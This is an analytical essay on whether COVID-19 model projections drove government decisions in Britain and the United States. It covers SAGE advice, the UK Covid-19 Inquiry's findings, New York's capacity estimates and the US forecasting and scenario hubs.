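The models' influence is hard to separate from that of hospital data and events in Italy. Estimates of when British intensive care would fill depended on the number of patients already there, and the collapse of hospitals in Lombardy made those estimates believable. Italy's national lockdown, imposed on 9 March, showed that a European democracy could do it. Ferguson described the effect on scientists in an interview with *The Times* that December: "And then Italy did it. And we realised we could."

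### Did the advisers plan too much for the worst case?

Birch argues that SAGE's members relied too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions. This is nearly the opposite of the common criticism that SAGE was not cautious enough.

Stockpiling masks for the worst case also prepares a government for anything milder, but Birch argues that planning for the worst fails when a milder situation calls for a different strategy. Suppose that no vaccine, treatment or effective contact tracing will ever arrive and that people will return to their old habits as soon as they can. Suppression then only postpones the epidemic to the winter, when hospitals are busiest, and a flattened spring wave may be better. If any one of those assumptions is false, suppression allows time for something useful to happen, and deliberately accepting a large spring wave would be a terrible mistake. By planning as if all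 of them were true, SAGE ruled out the strategy that would work best if things went better.

The worst case also included two overly optimistic assumptions, which made delay look safe. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, near the low end of serious estimates, and that surveillance would reveal the epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

A defender of the original plan could point out that the feared winter wave did come. Britain's official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 six months later. Birch replies that even this wave left the country well short of the immunity the plan required, so reaching it through infection would have killed many more people. Vallance has since accepted part of the criticism. The BBC reported that he told the Inquiry scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce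 a manageable wave.

Birch's argument explains the written advice well, but the emails suggest that it is incomplete. Riley agreed with the Institute for Government, a research organisation, that ministers' wish to avoid a lockdown had shaped the questions they put to SAGE. Ferguson wrote of the Treasury's fears and the limited support for strict measures. The pessimistic assumptions may have lasted so long partly because they supported a policy ministers already preferred.

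### The Inquiry's verdict and the figure of 23,000

Hallett's report on these decisions appeared on 20 November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), she judged that the UK's four governments had done "too little, too late". She rejected the criticism that they were wrong to lock down on 23 March, and found that they should have done so a week earlier. If they had introduced restrictions sooner still, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

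The Inquiry also estimated that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. This estimate comes from a model too: Ferguson's group simulated the first wave with the restrictions starting earlier. The Inquiry's executive summary says that modelling "established" the reduction.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to that word in a letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. The regulator also found a more serious problem. The Inquiry had presented the simulation as showing the effect of imposing only the compulsory lockdown a week earlier, but Ferguson confirmed that it had also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March forward a week, to 9 March. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definitive. He stood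 by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence, and noted that the original paper had not made its assumption about the voluntary measures clear.

Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the precision of the 23,000 figure. The simulation assumes that the same restrictions would have had the same effect a week earlier, when the public had seen less of the epidemic and might have been less willing to comply. It also stops on 1 July, so it leaves out later waves. Medley writes that earlier restrictions of the same length and effect would clearly have prevented deaths in the first wave, but that a smaller first wave would have made later waves more likely and larger.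 It is therefore much safer to conclude that earlier restrictions would have reduced first-wave deaths than to say by how many, and nobody can check the number against what happened.

### The United States

Report 9 also reached Washington. On 16 March 2020, President Donald Trump asked Americans to avoid gatherings and work from home for 15 days. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's coronavirus response, told reporters that day that new results from a model developed with British groups had pointed to social distancing as the most effective measure.

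On 24 March, Trump said he hoped to have the country open by Easter, 12 April. On 29 March he instead extended the guidance to 30 April, citing the projection that 2.2 million Americans could have died without any action. Two days later, Birx and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, showed the public a slide with a projection of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths even with distancing. The White House did not publish the calculation behind that range.

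This sequence comes closer to showing that projections had a decisive influence than anything in the British record. The president announced one plan, his advisers showed him projections, and he then announced a different plan and gave a projection as a reason. Fauci said on television the next day that he and Birx had leaned over the desk in the Oval Office and shown Trump the data, and that Trump had shaken his head and said, "I guess we got to do it."

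However, Fauci was describing the success of his own advice, and Trump had other reasons to change course. Trump spoke repeatedly about the scenes at Elmhurst Hospital in Queens, near his childhood home, where refrigerated trucks were collecting the dead. *The New York Times* reported that his political advisers had shown him polls in which voters strongly preferred to keep the restrictions. The decision also mattered less than it seemed to, because the federal guidance was voluntary and governors issued the orders that closed businesses and kept people at home.

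One of the models the White House used came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. Birx often referred to it. IHME's first projection, on 26 March, put American deaths over the following four months at about 81,000, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. IHME fitted a bell-shaped curve to the deaths so far, with its shape based on places such as Wuhan where the first wave had already passed. Most epidemic models instead simulate how infected people pass on the virus. IHME's method more or less guaranteed that projected deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen, provided that states kept distancing in place.

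Deaths did not fall as quickly as IHME projected. On 8 April, IHME cut its projection to about 60,000 deaths by early August, and the reported toll passed that number before the end of April. Its intervals were also too narrow. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that as many as 70% of states' next-day death counts fell outside the early forecasts' 95% intervals. A model this optimistic could have encouraged officials to relax too soon, although its popularity in the White House doesn't prove that it did.

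IHME's projections can't have caused the first American stay-at-home orders, because California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York had all announced theirs before IHME published its first projection. But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a different projection to ask for federal help. On 18 March he wrote to Trump that 56% of the state's residents, more than 25 million people, could catch the virus within eight weeks. Given the letter, he probably had that projection in mind when he issued the stay-at-home order the next day.

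### New York's beds and ventilators

New York is a clearer test because its governor gave figures for the state's needs before the wave arrived. On 24 March, Andrew Cuomo said the state would need up to 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds. It had 53,000 and 3,000 respectively. He also asked for 30,000 ventilators. The state had drawn on several sets of projections, including work by the consultancy McKinsey.

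Cuomo had already ordered every hospital to expand its capacity by at least half. The army helped turn the Javits convention centre in Manhattan into a hospital, and the navy sent the USNS *Comfort*, a hospital ship with 1,000 beds. In mid-April, the number of COVID-19 patients in the state's hospitals peaked at about 18,800, less than a seventh of the projected need. About 5,000 of them were in intensive care. By then, New York was lending ventilators to Michigan and Maryland. The Javits centre treated roughly 1,100 patients and the ship fewer than 200.

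The stay-at-home order, which took effect on 22 March, may explain part of the gap. But Cuomo gave the higher figures after issuing the order, and he presented them as what the state would need. In May he said the experts' projections "were all wrong."

The expansion could still have been sensible. A patient who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one will usually die. That loss is so large compared with the cost of a spare machine that the cost-loss rule favours buying far more than the average forecast suggests. But the rule does not justify buying for the highest number anyone has calculated, and Cuomo gave no probability for his. Ventilators were also scarce nationally in late March, so one that stood unused in New York might have saved a life in another state.

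### Did governments copy one another?

Governments with very different epidemics locked down at nearly the same time, which suggests that their neighbours' decisions may have influenced them more than their models did.

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*. They recorded when each member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted measures such as closing schools and workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting movement. They then estimated the chance that a country that had not yet adopted a measure would do so on a given day. Their statistical model accounted for how many other countries had already acted, the country's own cases and deaths, and features such as its hospital capacity, population density and strength of democracy.

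The number of countries that had already acted was a strong predictor of a government's decision to act. A country's own cases, deaths and hospital capacity were much weaker predictors. Strong democracies were slower to act but responded more to what other countries had done.

These results fit poorly with the idea that each government locked down when its modellers calculated that its hospitals would fill. If that had been the usual reason, countries with more patients and fewer beds should have acted noticeably earlier. But the study can't show that projections were unimportant, because the researchers did not measure which projections ministers had seen. Report 9 circulated internationally within days. If two governments read it in the same week and acted on it, one would appear in these data to have copied the other. Governments also watched the same television pictures from Lombardy,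 and neighbouring countries tend to have outbreaks at similar times.

Copying other countries only partly explains Britain's lockdown. Italy, Spain and France had all imposed national lockdowns by 17 March, but British ministers waited another six days. The other countries' example seems to have made a lockdown thinkable in Britain, but not to have determined when it began.

### How far the projections counted

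British officials received and considered the projections, but the record does not show that these determined whether Britain locked down. Hospitals were filling and most of western Europe had already closed, so the government would very probably have ordered a lockdown by the end of March without Report 9. The models are more likely to have influenced the date. Together with the higher case estimates of 13 March, they showed ministers how little time was left before the wards filled, and a few days mattered a great deal because infections were doubling roughly every four days.

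Projections were probably decisive in extending the American guidance, although the main evidence for this is the account of one of the people who presented them. Governors considered projections before issuing the first stay-at-home orders, but there is no good evidence of what they would have done without them. The White House considered IHME's model, but it came too late to be decisive for those early orders.

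New York's expansion of hospital capacity is the strongest case of model projections decisively influencing a government decision. When Cuomo announced that the state would need 140,000 beds, it had only about 3,000 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Neither that count nor any other government's actions would have led him to that number.

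## Did British ministers follow the projections after the first lockdown?

After March 2020 the British government kept nearly the same scientific advisers but used their advice very differently, so its later decisions make a useful comparison. Boris Johnson remained prime minister throughout, and Vallance and Whitty continued to lead SAGE. Medley co-chaired SPI-M-O until early 2022 with Angela McLean, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, who was co-chair from 27 March 2020 until the committee closed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *23 November 2023* (2023).

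### September 2020: the circuit breaker

By 21 September 2020, new infections may have been doubling every seven days, according to SAGE minutes that the UK Government later published. SAGE advised that no single measure was likely to stop the growth and gave ministers a shortlist to consider introducing immediately. The list began with a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown meant to bring infections back to a low level, and also included working from home and a ban on visiting other people's homes.

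That day Vallance showed the public that if cases doubled every week, there would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October and more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. He said this was not a prediction. By mid-October, reported cases had reached only about a third of 50,000 a day, but deaths passed 200 a day before the end of October.

Johnson rejected the circuit breaker. On 22 September he asked people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs to close at 10 p.m. According to Hallett, Johnson had consulted dissenting scientists, including Heneghan, and Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, at a meeting on 20 September.

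The Treasury also opposed the idea. It advised the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly" and called the likely economic damage "catastrophic", but did not consider in its paper what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker. In October, Johnson asked what the government would achieve by "smashing up the economy" without knowing how many times it would have to do so. His question was reasonable, because a two-week lockdown, like suppression in March, would mainly have bought time, and no large trial had yet shown that a vaccine worked.

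The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have shortened England's second lockdown or possibly avoided it. Wales's experience gives some reason for caution about that conclusion. According to the Inquiry's account, reproduced by the blogger Owl (2025) in *Covid Inquiry*, the Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, asked for modelling of a "firebreak" on 11 October and began one on 23 October. Wales still had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. The Inquiry thinks the likely causes were failed local restrictions, the firebreak's late start and a hasty relaxation afterwards. An English circuit breaker might have started earlier, but Johnson could easily have relaxed it just as hastily.

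### October 2020: the second lockdown and the chart

In the five weeks after SAGE's advice, the number of COVID-19 patients in English hospitals rose from about 1,300 to about 9,000. France and Germany announced new national restrictions on 28 October. On 31 October, Johnson announced a four-week lockdown for England, starting on 5 November. A committee of ministers had made the decision. According to Hallett, the full Cabinet learned of it only a few hours before the announcement, when the media were already discussing it.

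At the press conference, Vallance showed a chart of possible winter deaths from four modelling groups. The highest curve passed 4,000 deaths a day in December. It came from SPI-M-O's preparatory work on winter scenarios, which assumed no new restrictions and was already about three weeks old. Heneghan and others pointed out that this curve implied roughly 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual number was below 300. Nobody could test the December peak once the government had imposed a lockdown, but the curve had already proved too high.

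Hallett describes these as draft reasonable worst-case scenarios, which the government used in its public case for the lockdown. Newspapers and some politicians then attacked the modellers when the deaths did not occur. Whitty told the Inquiry that the modellers had never meant such scenarios as predictions or presented them that way. That may be true of the written papers, but viewers who see a line rising to 4,000 on television minutes before the prime minister announces a lockdown will naturally take it for a forecast. The Office for Statistics Regulation responded by asking the government to publish the data and assumptions behind such figures.

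The chart is poor evidence that projections caused the lockdown. SAGE had been warning of exponential growth since September. The main changes since then were that hospitals were filling and neighbouring countries had acted. Ministers considered the projections and may have chosen the date based on estimates of when beds would run out, but they used the 4,000 figure mainly to explain the decision to the public.

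When the lockdown ended on 2 December, the more transmissible Alpha variant was already spreading. A parliamentary report, *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, records that a third national lockdown began on 6 January 2021 and that daily deaths peaked at 1,820 on 20 January. These deaths do not vindicate the chart, because its projections assumed neither a new variant nor a lockdown.

### February 2021: easing in steps

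The next plan came out of repeated exchanges between modellers and officials. SPI-M-O took modelling of how to ease restrictions to SAGE on 4, 11 and 18 February, each time with papers from Imperial and the University of Warwick (SPI-M-O, 2021). The teams compared faster and slower schedules under different assumptions about vaccines. In the models, lifting restrictions sooner led to a larger wave because fewer people would have been vaccinated by then. Whitty told MPs in March that even the most optimistic scenarios included at least 30,000 more deaths.

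On 22 February, Johnson published a plan with four steps at least five weeks apart, the last no earlier than 21 June. Before each step, ministers would check the vaccination programme, the evidence that vaccines prevented serious illness, the risk to hospitals and any new variants. They took the first three steps on the earliest possible dates, and hospital numbers fell through the spring.

Modellers and officials were by then working much more closely. The head of the Covid-19 Taskforce, the Cabinet Office unit that coordinated the response, had attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings since December 2020. Hallett adds that McLean often attended the Taskforce's meetings from January 2021 to answer questions about modelling, and that two SPI-M-O members worked there part-time. Officials clearly considered the projections in detail, and the projections probably influenced the gaps between steps.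 But the government had already reopened too early in 2020 and now had a vaccine to wait for, so it might well have gone slowly anyway.

### June 2021: the Delta delay

By June the Delta variant, which spread faster than Alpha, was causing most new cases. The modellers now projected that taking the last step on 21 June could lead to a large wave of hospital admissions. Waiting would give more adults time to get a second dose, which protected much better against Delta than one dose did. On 14 June, when English hospitals had only about 1,000 COVID-19 patients, Johnson postponed the step by four weeks, to 19 July.

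This delay is the best British evidence of a projection changing a decision. After receiving the projection, ministers moved a published date back for the reason the modellers had given, rather than in response to full hospital wards. They might have delayed without a model because they could see that cases were rising quickly, but they could not have worked out from case counts alone what four more weeks of vaccination would achieve. The Inquiry approved of the delay, according to the summary that Owl reproduces.

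The modellers were less successful at predicting what would happen after the reopening. On 18 July, Ferguson said that 100,000 cases a day were almost inevitable. Reported cases had just peaked at about 55,000 a day and fell by nearly half over the next two weeks, perhaps because schools had closed for the summer and many people were isolating. The delay could still have been the right choice, since it allowed millions more vaccinations.

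### December 2021: Omicron

SPI-M-O (2021) called the emergence of Omicron "deeply concerning" in a statement published on 8 December. That day Johnson announced "Plan B", which included advice to work from home and compulsory vaccine or test certificates for nightclubs and large events. Committee minutes in evidence at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that ministers were adopting an amended version of a package the government had set out in September.

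SAGE then advised that Plan B would not be enough. In its minutes for 16 December, it projected that without further measures, hospital admissions in England would peak at 3,000 a day or more, and considerably higher in some scenarios. It said ministers would have to tighten restrictions "very soon" to prevent this. In a separate statement, SPI-M-O gave a short-term forecast that admissions were highly likely to reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year.

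Ministers considered these numbers. Government slides from that week, now an exhibit at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, cover the modelling and its uncertainty, plans for a large wave under existing policies, and options for further restrictions. The Cabinet met on 20 December and imposed no new restrictions in England. Johnson said the government still needed to learn more about Omicron's severity and the effect of boosters. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules after Christmas.

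The number of hospital admissions depended heavily on how severe Omicron was. SPI-M-O explained a few days later that if Omicron was 20% less likely than Delta to put people in hospital, it would cause four times as many admissions as if it was 80% less likely. For example, if a wave would have put 10,000 people in hospital at Delta's severity, Omicron would put 8,000 there in the first case and 2,000 in the second. SPI-M-O also warned that the early data included few older people. The main British studies of severity came out only after the Cabinet had met.

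The short-term forecast performed well. Admissions in England were around 2,000 a day at the end of December and peaked at roughly 2,400, below the 3,000 in SAGE's projection. The published scenarios had ranged from 600 to 6,000 deaths a day without more action, according to The Spectator Australia's *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* (2022), but the actual number stayed below 300.

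Sunak said in August 2022 that he had flown home early from California and argued against a lockdown. He was then campaigning for the Conservative leadership among party members who disliked lockdowns, so his account warrants the same caution as a modeller's account of a model's influence. The decision may also have been unwise even though the outcome was good. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry counted more than 30,000 deaths between November 2021 and June 2022, and judged that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

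### "We generally model what we are asked to model"

On 18 December 2021, Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, asked Medley on Twitter why the published scenarios did not include a much milder Omicron. Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. If Omicron turned out to be mild, ministers would not have to act, so modelling that scenario would not help them choose between restrictions.

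A written submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly defends SAGE on the grounds that its job was to advise ministers, not to tell them what to do. The Inquiry's evidence partly supports Medley. Vallance told Hallett that the government often asked questions too detailed for the available evidence, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. But the committee's members initiated much of its research themselves, so they were free to model a milder variant without being asked.

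Medley's argument also leaves out the probabilities that the cost-loss rule requires. Ministers could not judge how likely the bad outcomes were without considering that Omicron might be mild. Someone who sees only scenarios that require action may conclude that action is probably necessary.

The criticism can go too far, however. *The Spectator Australia* suggests that SAGE may have discarded South African data on Omicron's mildness, but SPI-M-O's chairs compiled further work on how the results depended on Omicron's properties. Their statement was dated 19 December, the day before the Cabinet met, and published four days later (SPI-M-O, 2021). The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) labelled its severity assumptions on its slides and tested other assumptions. It found, for example, that shifting Omicron's assumed arrival by two days could substantially change the timing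 of the peak, and with it the effect of restrictions. Medley later told *The Spectator Australia* that the modellers had made sure the people they spoke to understood.

### What differed between the decisions

| Decision | COVID-19 patients in English hospitals | What the projections favoured | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | About 1,300 | A short lockdown | Refused |
| October 2020 | About 9,000 | A lockdown | Imposed one |
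| February 2021 | About 15,000, and falling | Slow easing | Eased in steps |
| June 2021 | About 1,000 | Keeping existing rules for longer | Delayed reopening |
| December 2021 | About 7,000 | Restrictions beyond Plan B | Kept to Plan B |

Hospital numbers explain why Johnson accepted in October what he had refused in September, but not two decisions ministers made in 2021. Ministers acted on a projection in June, when about 1,000 patients were in hospital, and declined to act on one in December, when there were about 7,000.

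Ministers followed the projections more readily when they did not have to impose new restrictions. In February and June 2021, restrictions were already in place and ministers had to decide how long to keep them. Each extra week allowed more vaccinations, so modellers could compare schedules and show ministers a definite benefit from waiting. In September 2020, SAGE could offer only a short lockdown of uncertain benefit. In December 2021, it could compare degrees of restriction, but the benefit of each depended on Omicron's severity, which nobody yet knew.

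Imposing restrictions also became politically harder. In November 2020, 34 Conservative MPs voted against the second lockdown. About 50 opposed the delay to reopening in June 2021, and about 100 voted against the Plan B certificates that December. By then Johnson was also answering questions about parties in Downing Street during earlier lockdowns, and would have found it very hard to order another lockdown.

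The 4,000 chart also gave ministers and journalists a reason to distrust alarming scenarios. This may have made the Omicron numbers easier to dismiss, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Five decisions are too few to measure how much each factor mattered, especially since several of these factors changed together in 2021.

### Did ministers understand and challenge the advice?

Hallett found that ministers often struggled with scientific material and did not grasp the difference between a forecast and a scenario. Her evidence includes Vallance's private notes, in which he wrote on 22 July 2020 that Johnson "just couldn't get" the concept of doubling times. Two months later, SAGE based its warning on a doubling time. Vallance wrote the notes in frustration at the end of long days, but Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, also told the Inquiry that many ministers lacked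 confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Johnson dismissed the Inquiry's report as "muddled", according to Newswav (2025).

Ministers rarely questioned the modellers directly, because SAGE's advice reached them through Whitty and Vallance. Mark Woolhouse, a member of SPI-M-O, complained that written consensus statements left out minority views and gave ministers too few options. Hallett thinks the consensus approach worked on the whole, but she wants future minutes to record how confident the group is and what causes the uncertainty. She also suggests that advisers give decision-makers a range of options.

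The scientists seldom learned how ministers used their work. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SAGE's behavioural science group, told the Inquiry that it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions the advice had affected. Advisers who claim to have influenced a decision may therefore be mistaken, even if they are sincere.

### The missing economic analysis

SAGE did not assess economic effects, and the government had no equivalent body for economics. Officials discussed creating one in June 2020 but decided that the Treasury could do the work. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that the Treasury never estimated how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. She said there were too many unknowns, above all how people would behave.

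Epidemiologists also had to deal with the difficulty of predicting human behaviour, and they still produced scenarios with stated assumptions. Without economic scenarios, ministers could not make the comparison that the cost-loss rule requires. The Treasury's September paper, for example, described the harm from a circuit breaker as if the economy would otherwise carry on normally, although an uncontrolled epidemic would also keep customers at home. In October, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis".

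Relations between epidemic and economic modellers were poor. In January 2021 the government gave departments a simplified epidemic model to teach officials how infections spread. The Treasury modified its copy, and McLean and Warner worried that it might use the modified version to make decisions. McLean had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model. Lombardelli thought a single model of both the epidemic and the economy was unworkable, but Hallett heard evidence that one was possible and wants the government to try to build it.

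### The recommendations and the government's response

Several of Hallett's 19 formal recommendations concern scientific advice. She asked the government to invite representatives of the devolved governments to SAGE from the start of an emergency, keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open applications, and give advisers clear terms, support and pay for extended work. She also recommended that the government routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, and set up a central taskforce to commission advice and bring it together for ministers.

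The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March 2026 that it broadly agreed. It has changed its guidance so that the devolved governments' chief scientific advisers can observe SAGE from the start. It promised to refresh its existing expert register during 2026, but treated open applications as a longer-term ambition. It also promised to update advisers' terms by 2027, with guidance on when to compensate their employers. It has drafted plans for a Cabinet Office taskforce for a future pandemic, and tested parts of them in a national exercise in autumn 2025.

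The government was more guarded about publication. It said it would try to release SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but that the ministers in office at the time should decide whether publishing some advice might do harm. It made no such commitment for economic analysis, so in another emergency the public might again see the scientific case for a restriction without the economic case against it.

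Hallett made her most relevant proposals for the use of projections in the body of her report, not in the 19 formal recommendations. She called for modelling training for ministers and officials, a way of telling scientists how the government had used their advice, and Treasury models of what would happen with and without restrictions. The government said it had passed findings outside the formal recommendations to its policy teams "for consideration".

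## Did the open modelling hubs change decisions in the United States and Europe?

British modellers sat on a government committee whose advisers could show the prime minister a projection within days. The American and European modelling hubs had no such access. Any team could join them, and they published their results for anyone, including officials, to use or ignore. In the United States, the CDC used the results but had little power to act on them, because governors issued most of the orders that closed businesses or required masks.

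### What the CDC did with the forecasts

Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst founded the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in March 2020 and began collecting forecasts the next month. According to the hub's website, the laboratory had worked with the CDC on influenza forecasting since 2015 and became one of two CDC-funded influenza forecasting centres in September 2019. The CDC could therefore turn to people it already knew. More than 120 teams had contributed to the hub by April 2023 (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023, *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*).

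Teams had until 6 p.m. each Monday to submit their forecasts. By Tuesday morning, the Hub had posted its combined forecast and sent all the forecasts to the CDC, which published them on its website and in government situation updates. FiveThirtyEight, a data journalism site, also displayed some of them.

The CDC mainly used the forecasts to inform the public. On 15 May 2020 its director, Robert Redfield, wrote on Twitter that all 12 models the agency was tracking forecast that the American death toll would pass 100,000 by 1 June. The toll passed 100,000 on about 27 May. Many states were lifting restrictions that month and continued to do so after his warning.

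Lopez and colleagues also mention that planners of vaccine trials consulted county-level case forecasts when they chose trial sites. A trial compares infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers, so it finishes sooner where the virus is spreading. The forecasts can only have helped a little. County forecasts were less accurate than state ones and covered only the next four weeks, and in the two large mRNA vaccine trials, a volunteer's infection counted towards the main result only if it came at least four to six weeks after the first dose.

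Other claims are much broader. The CDC writes that case forecasts helped guide the "timing and intensity" of restrictions and the allocation of medical resources, but it doesn't name a restriction, a state or a date. Lopez and colleagues, many of whom worked at the CDC or the Hub, also give no example when they write that the forecasts influence policy.

State officials had other models to choose from. In the interview study *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina*, one health care manager recalled comparing about five models, and a local government official recalled relying on the health director to interpret them. California's health department showed hub results next to its own models on its dashboard, according to *Keeping a modeling-driven public health dashboard relevant*. Virginia had a university team that reran its scenarios every week or two and changed them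 when policymakers' needs changed. The Forecast Hub's directors concede in *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response* that a hub producing results for many places at once cannot tailor them to one government this way.

### Why the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

The CDC first posted the Hub's case forecasts on 6 August 2020. Reliable case forecasts would have given earlier warning than forecasts of deaths.

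The CDC checked the forecasts as the real numbers came in, and the 95% prediction intervals failed badly in November 2020, at the start of the winter wave. It kept publishing the forecasts until December 2021, when it stopped after the same failure in later surges. A public health agency that publishes a 95% interval is telling hospital managers how much risk to plan for, and for a year the CDC knew that these intervals could be far too narrow when a wave was growing. One could defend the delay by saying that the combined forecast usually beat the assumption of no change and that nobody had anything better, but the CDC could still have published wider intervals or attached a prominent warning.

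The best-documented decision that the case forecasts changed was only about whether to publish them. The CDC withdrew them but continued to publish forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions.

### The White House's 100 million infections

On 8 May 2022, the White House COVID-19 coordinator, Ashish Jha, said on television that the United States could see 100 million new infections that fall and winter. An official had told reporters two days earlier that this figure was the median of a range of outside experts' models, according to The Fiscal Times' *White House Prepares for Wave of 100M Covid Infections Later This Year*.

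Lee and McPhillips reported in CNN's *New White House Covid projection puzzles experts* that the projection had surprised some of the administration's own COVID-19 officials. The White House had not released the models behind it. When CNN asked the CDC about it, the agency referred the reporters to the White House. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had advised Biden, called modelling six months ahead "pixie dust" and worried that the administration was trying to pressure Congress, which was then considering a White House request for $22.5 billion in pandemic funding.

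Omicron had infected an estimated 130 to 140 million Americans the previous winter, so a projection of 100 million infections was not unreasonable. Reich said that such a wave was possible and worth preparing for, and another modeller told Prater (2022), in *Total U.S. cases of COVID could more than double late this year*, that it broadly matched his own work. But the projection was easy to misread. Prater's headline adds the 100 million projected infections, most of which nobody would report, to the 82 million reported cases.

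The White House was presenting a scenario projection based on the assumptions that Congress would provide no more money, people would take no extra precautions and no dramatically different variant would appear. An official told CNN that the exercise was "less about trying to predict" than about planning. Jha needed an estimate of what would happen without the money. The Forecast Hub did not produce one, since its forecasts ended after four weeks and were not based on any assumption about Congress. Even with the projection, Congress never approved the $22.5 billion.

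The Forecast Hub delivered its forecasts every week, and the CDC considered them when deciding what to tell the public. Neither the Hub's directors nor the agency's forecasters name a federal or state policy that would have been different without the forecasts.

### How a Scenario Hub round works

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub was designed for questions like Jha's. Researchers from seven institutions have run it since December 2020. Many of the teams started without funding, and the CDC later became the largest funder.

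Each round begins with a question from public health officials. The organisers usually choose two factors that are unknown or that a government could change, and give each two values, which makes four scenarios. In a typical round, one factor is a policy, such as whether to vaccinate a new age group, and the other is a property of the virus. Modellers and CDC staff spend one to three weeks agreeing on the details in weekly calls. Each team then runs its own model on all four scenarios. The teams compare and discuss their results, and any team may then revise its projections.

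The Scenario Hub then combines the projections. Since its early rounds, it has averaged the teams' probabilities, usually after discarding the highest and lowest at each value. In the earlier example, the two teams' ranges were 90 to 110 deaths and 190 to 210. The Forecast Hub's method would combine them into a range of 140 to 160. The Scenario Hub's method, with nothing discarded, would give a range of about 90 to 210, which would show officials that the modellers disagreed.

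The Hub took five weeks on average to get from agreed scenarios to published projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) found that a new variant then made the scenarios obsolete in half of the 14 public rounds. The organisers abandoned another round before publication because Omicron had appeared. Five weeks is far too slow for lockdown decisions, but vaccine advisers have more time because they usually know months ahead that a new product is coming.

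### The Delta round

The seventh round covered the Delta variant, and nine teams took part. The organisers wrote the scenarios at the end of June 2021, when American cases were near their lowest level since the pandemic began. The scenarios differed in how much more easily Delta spread than the earlier Alpha variant, with 60% as the higher value, and in whether vaccination would level off at 70% of eligible people or reach 80%.

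All four scenarios showed cases rising again. In the worst one, with the more transmissible Delta and 70% vaccination, the wave peaked in the second half of September. Truelove, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021*, later compared that scenario with what happened:

| In the peak week | Worst scenario, median | Reported |
|---|---|---|
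| Cases | 414,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 56,000 | 87,000 |
| Deaths | 5,900 | 14,000 |

The 95% interval for peak cases, 140,000 to 1,525,000, contained the actual peak. But in every scenario, reported cases were above the 95% interval for each of the first nine weeks. This is most likely because eight of the nine teams assumed that immunity from vaccines and past infections would not fade, so their models underestimated how many people Delta could infect.

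Truelove and colleagues say the projections were about right on timing, but Howerton and colleagues, an overlapping group, say they missed both the timing and the size of the wave. Both groups still think the round was a valuable warning. The projections did rank the states well. Seven of the ten states with the highest projected case rates for July were among the ten with the highest reported rates. That could have helped an official allocate staff or supplies, but much of the ranking came from vaccination rates, which the official could have looked up.

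In the models, reaching 80% vaccination coverage rather than 70% prevented about 1.5 million cases and 21,000 deaths by the end of the year. But the federal government was already trying to vaccinate as many people as it could, so this result gave it no new reason to change its policy.

Loo and colleagues say that the Delta rounds were "helpful in planning", but don't say who used them or what they planned. The best-known federal change in July 2021 was the CDC's advice, on the 27th, that vaccinated people should again wear masks indoors where the virus was spreading widely. The agency based this on new evidence that vaccinated people could pass on Delta. By then, case counts were also more alarming than the projections. The teams' median projection for July was 516,000 cases, and states reported 1,256,000.

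The Hub's most accurate projections had no clearer effect. Those for the Omicron wave came out on 31 December 2021, about two weeks before American cases peaked, and the organisers revised them 11 days later. The decisions the Hub claims to have influenced were all about vaccines.

### Vaccinating children aged 5 to 11

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that advises the CDC on who should receive each vaccine. In autumn 2021 it had to decide whether to recommend Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. These children rarely became seriously ill, so it mattered whether vaccinating them would also protect other people.

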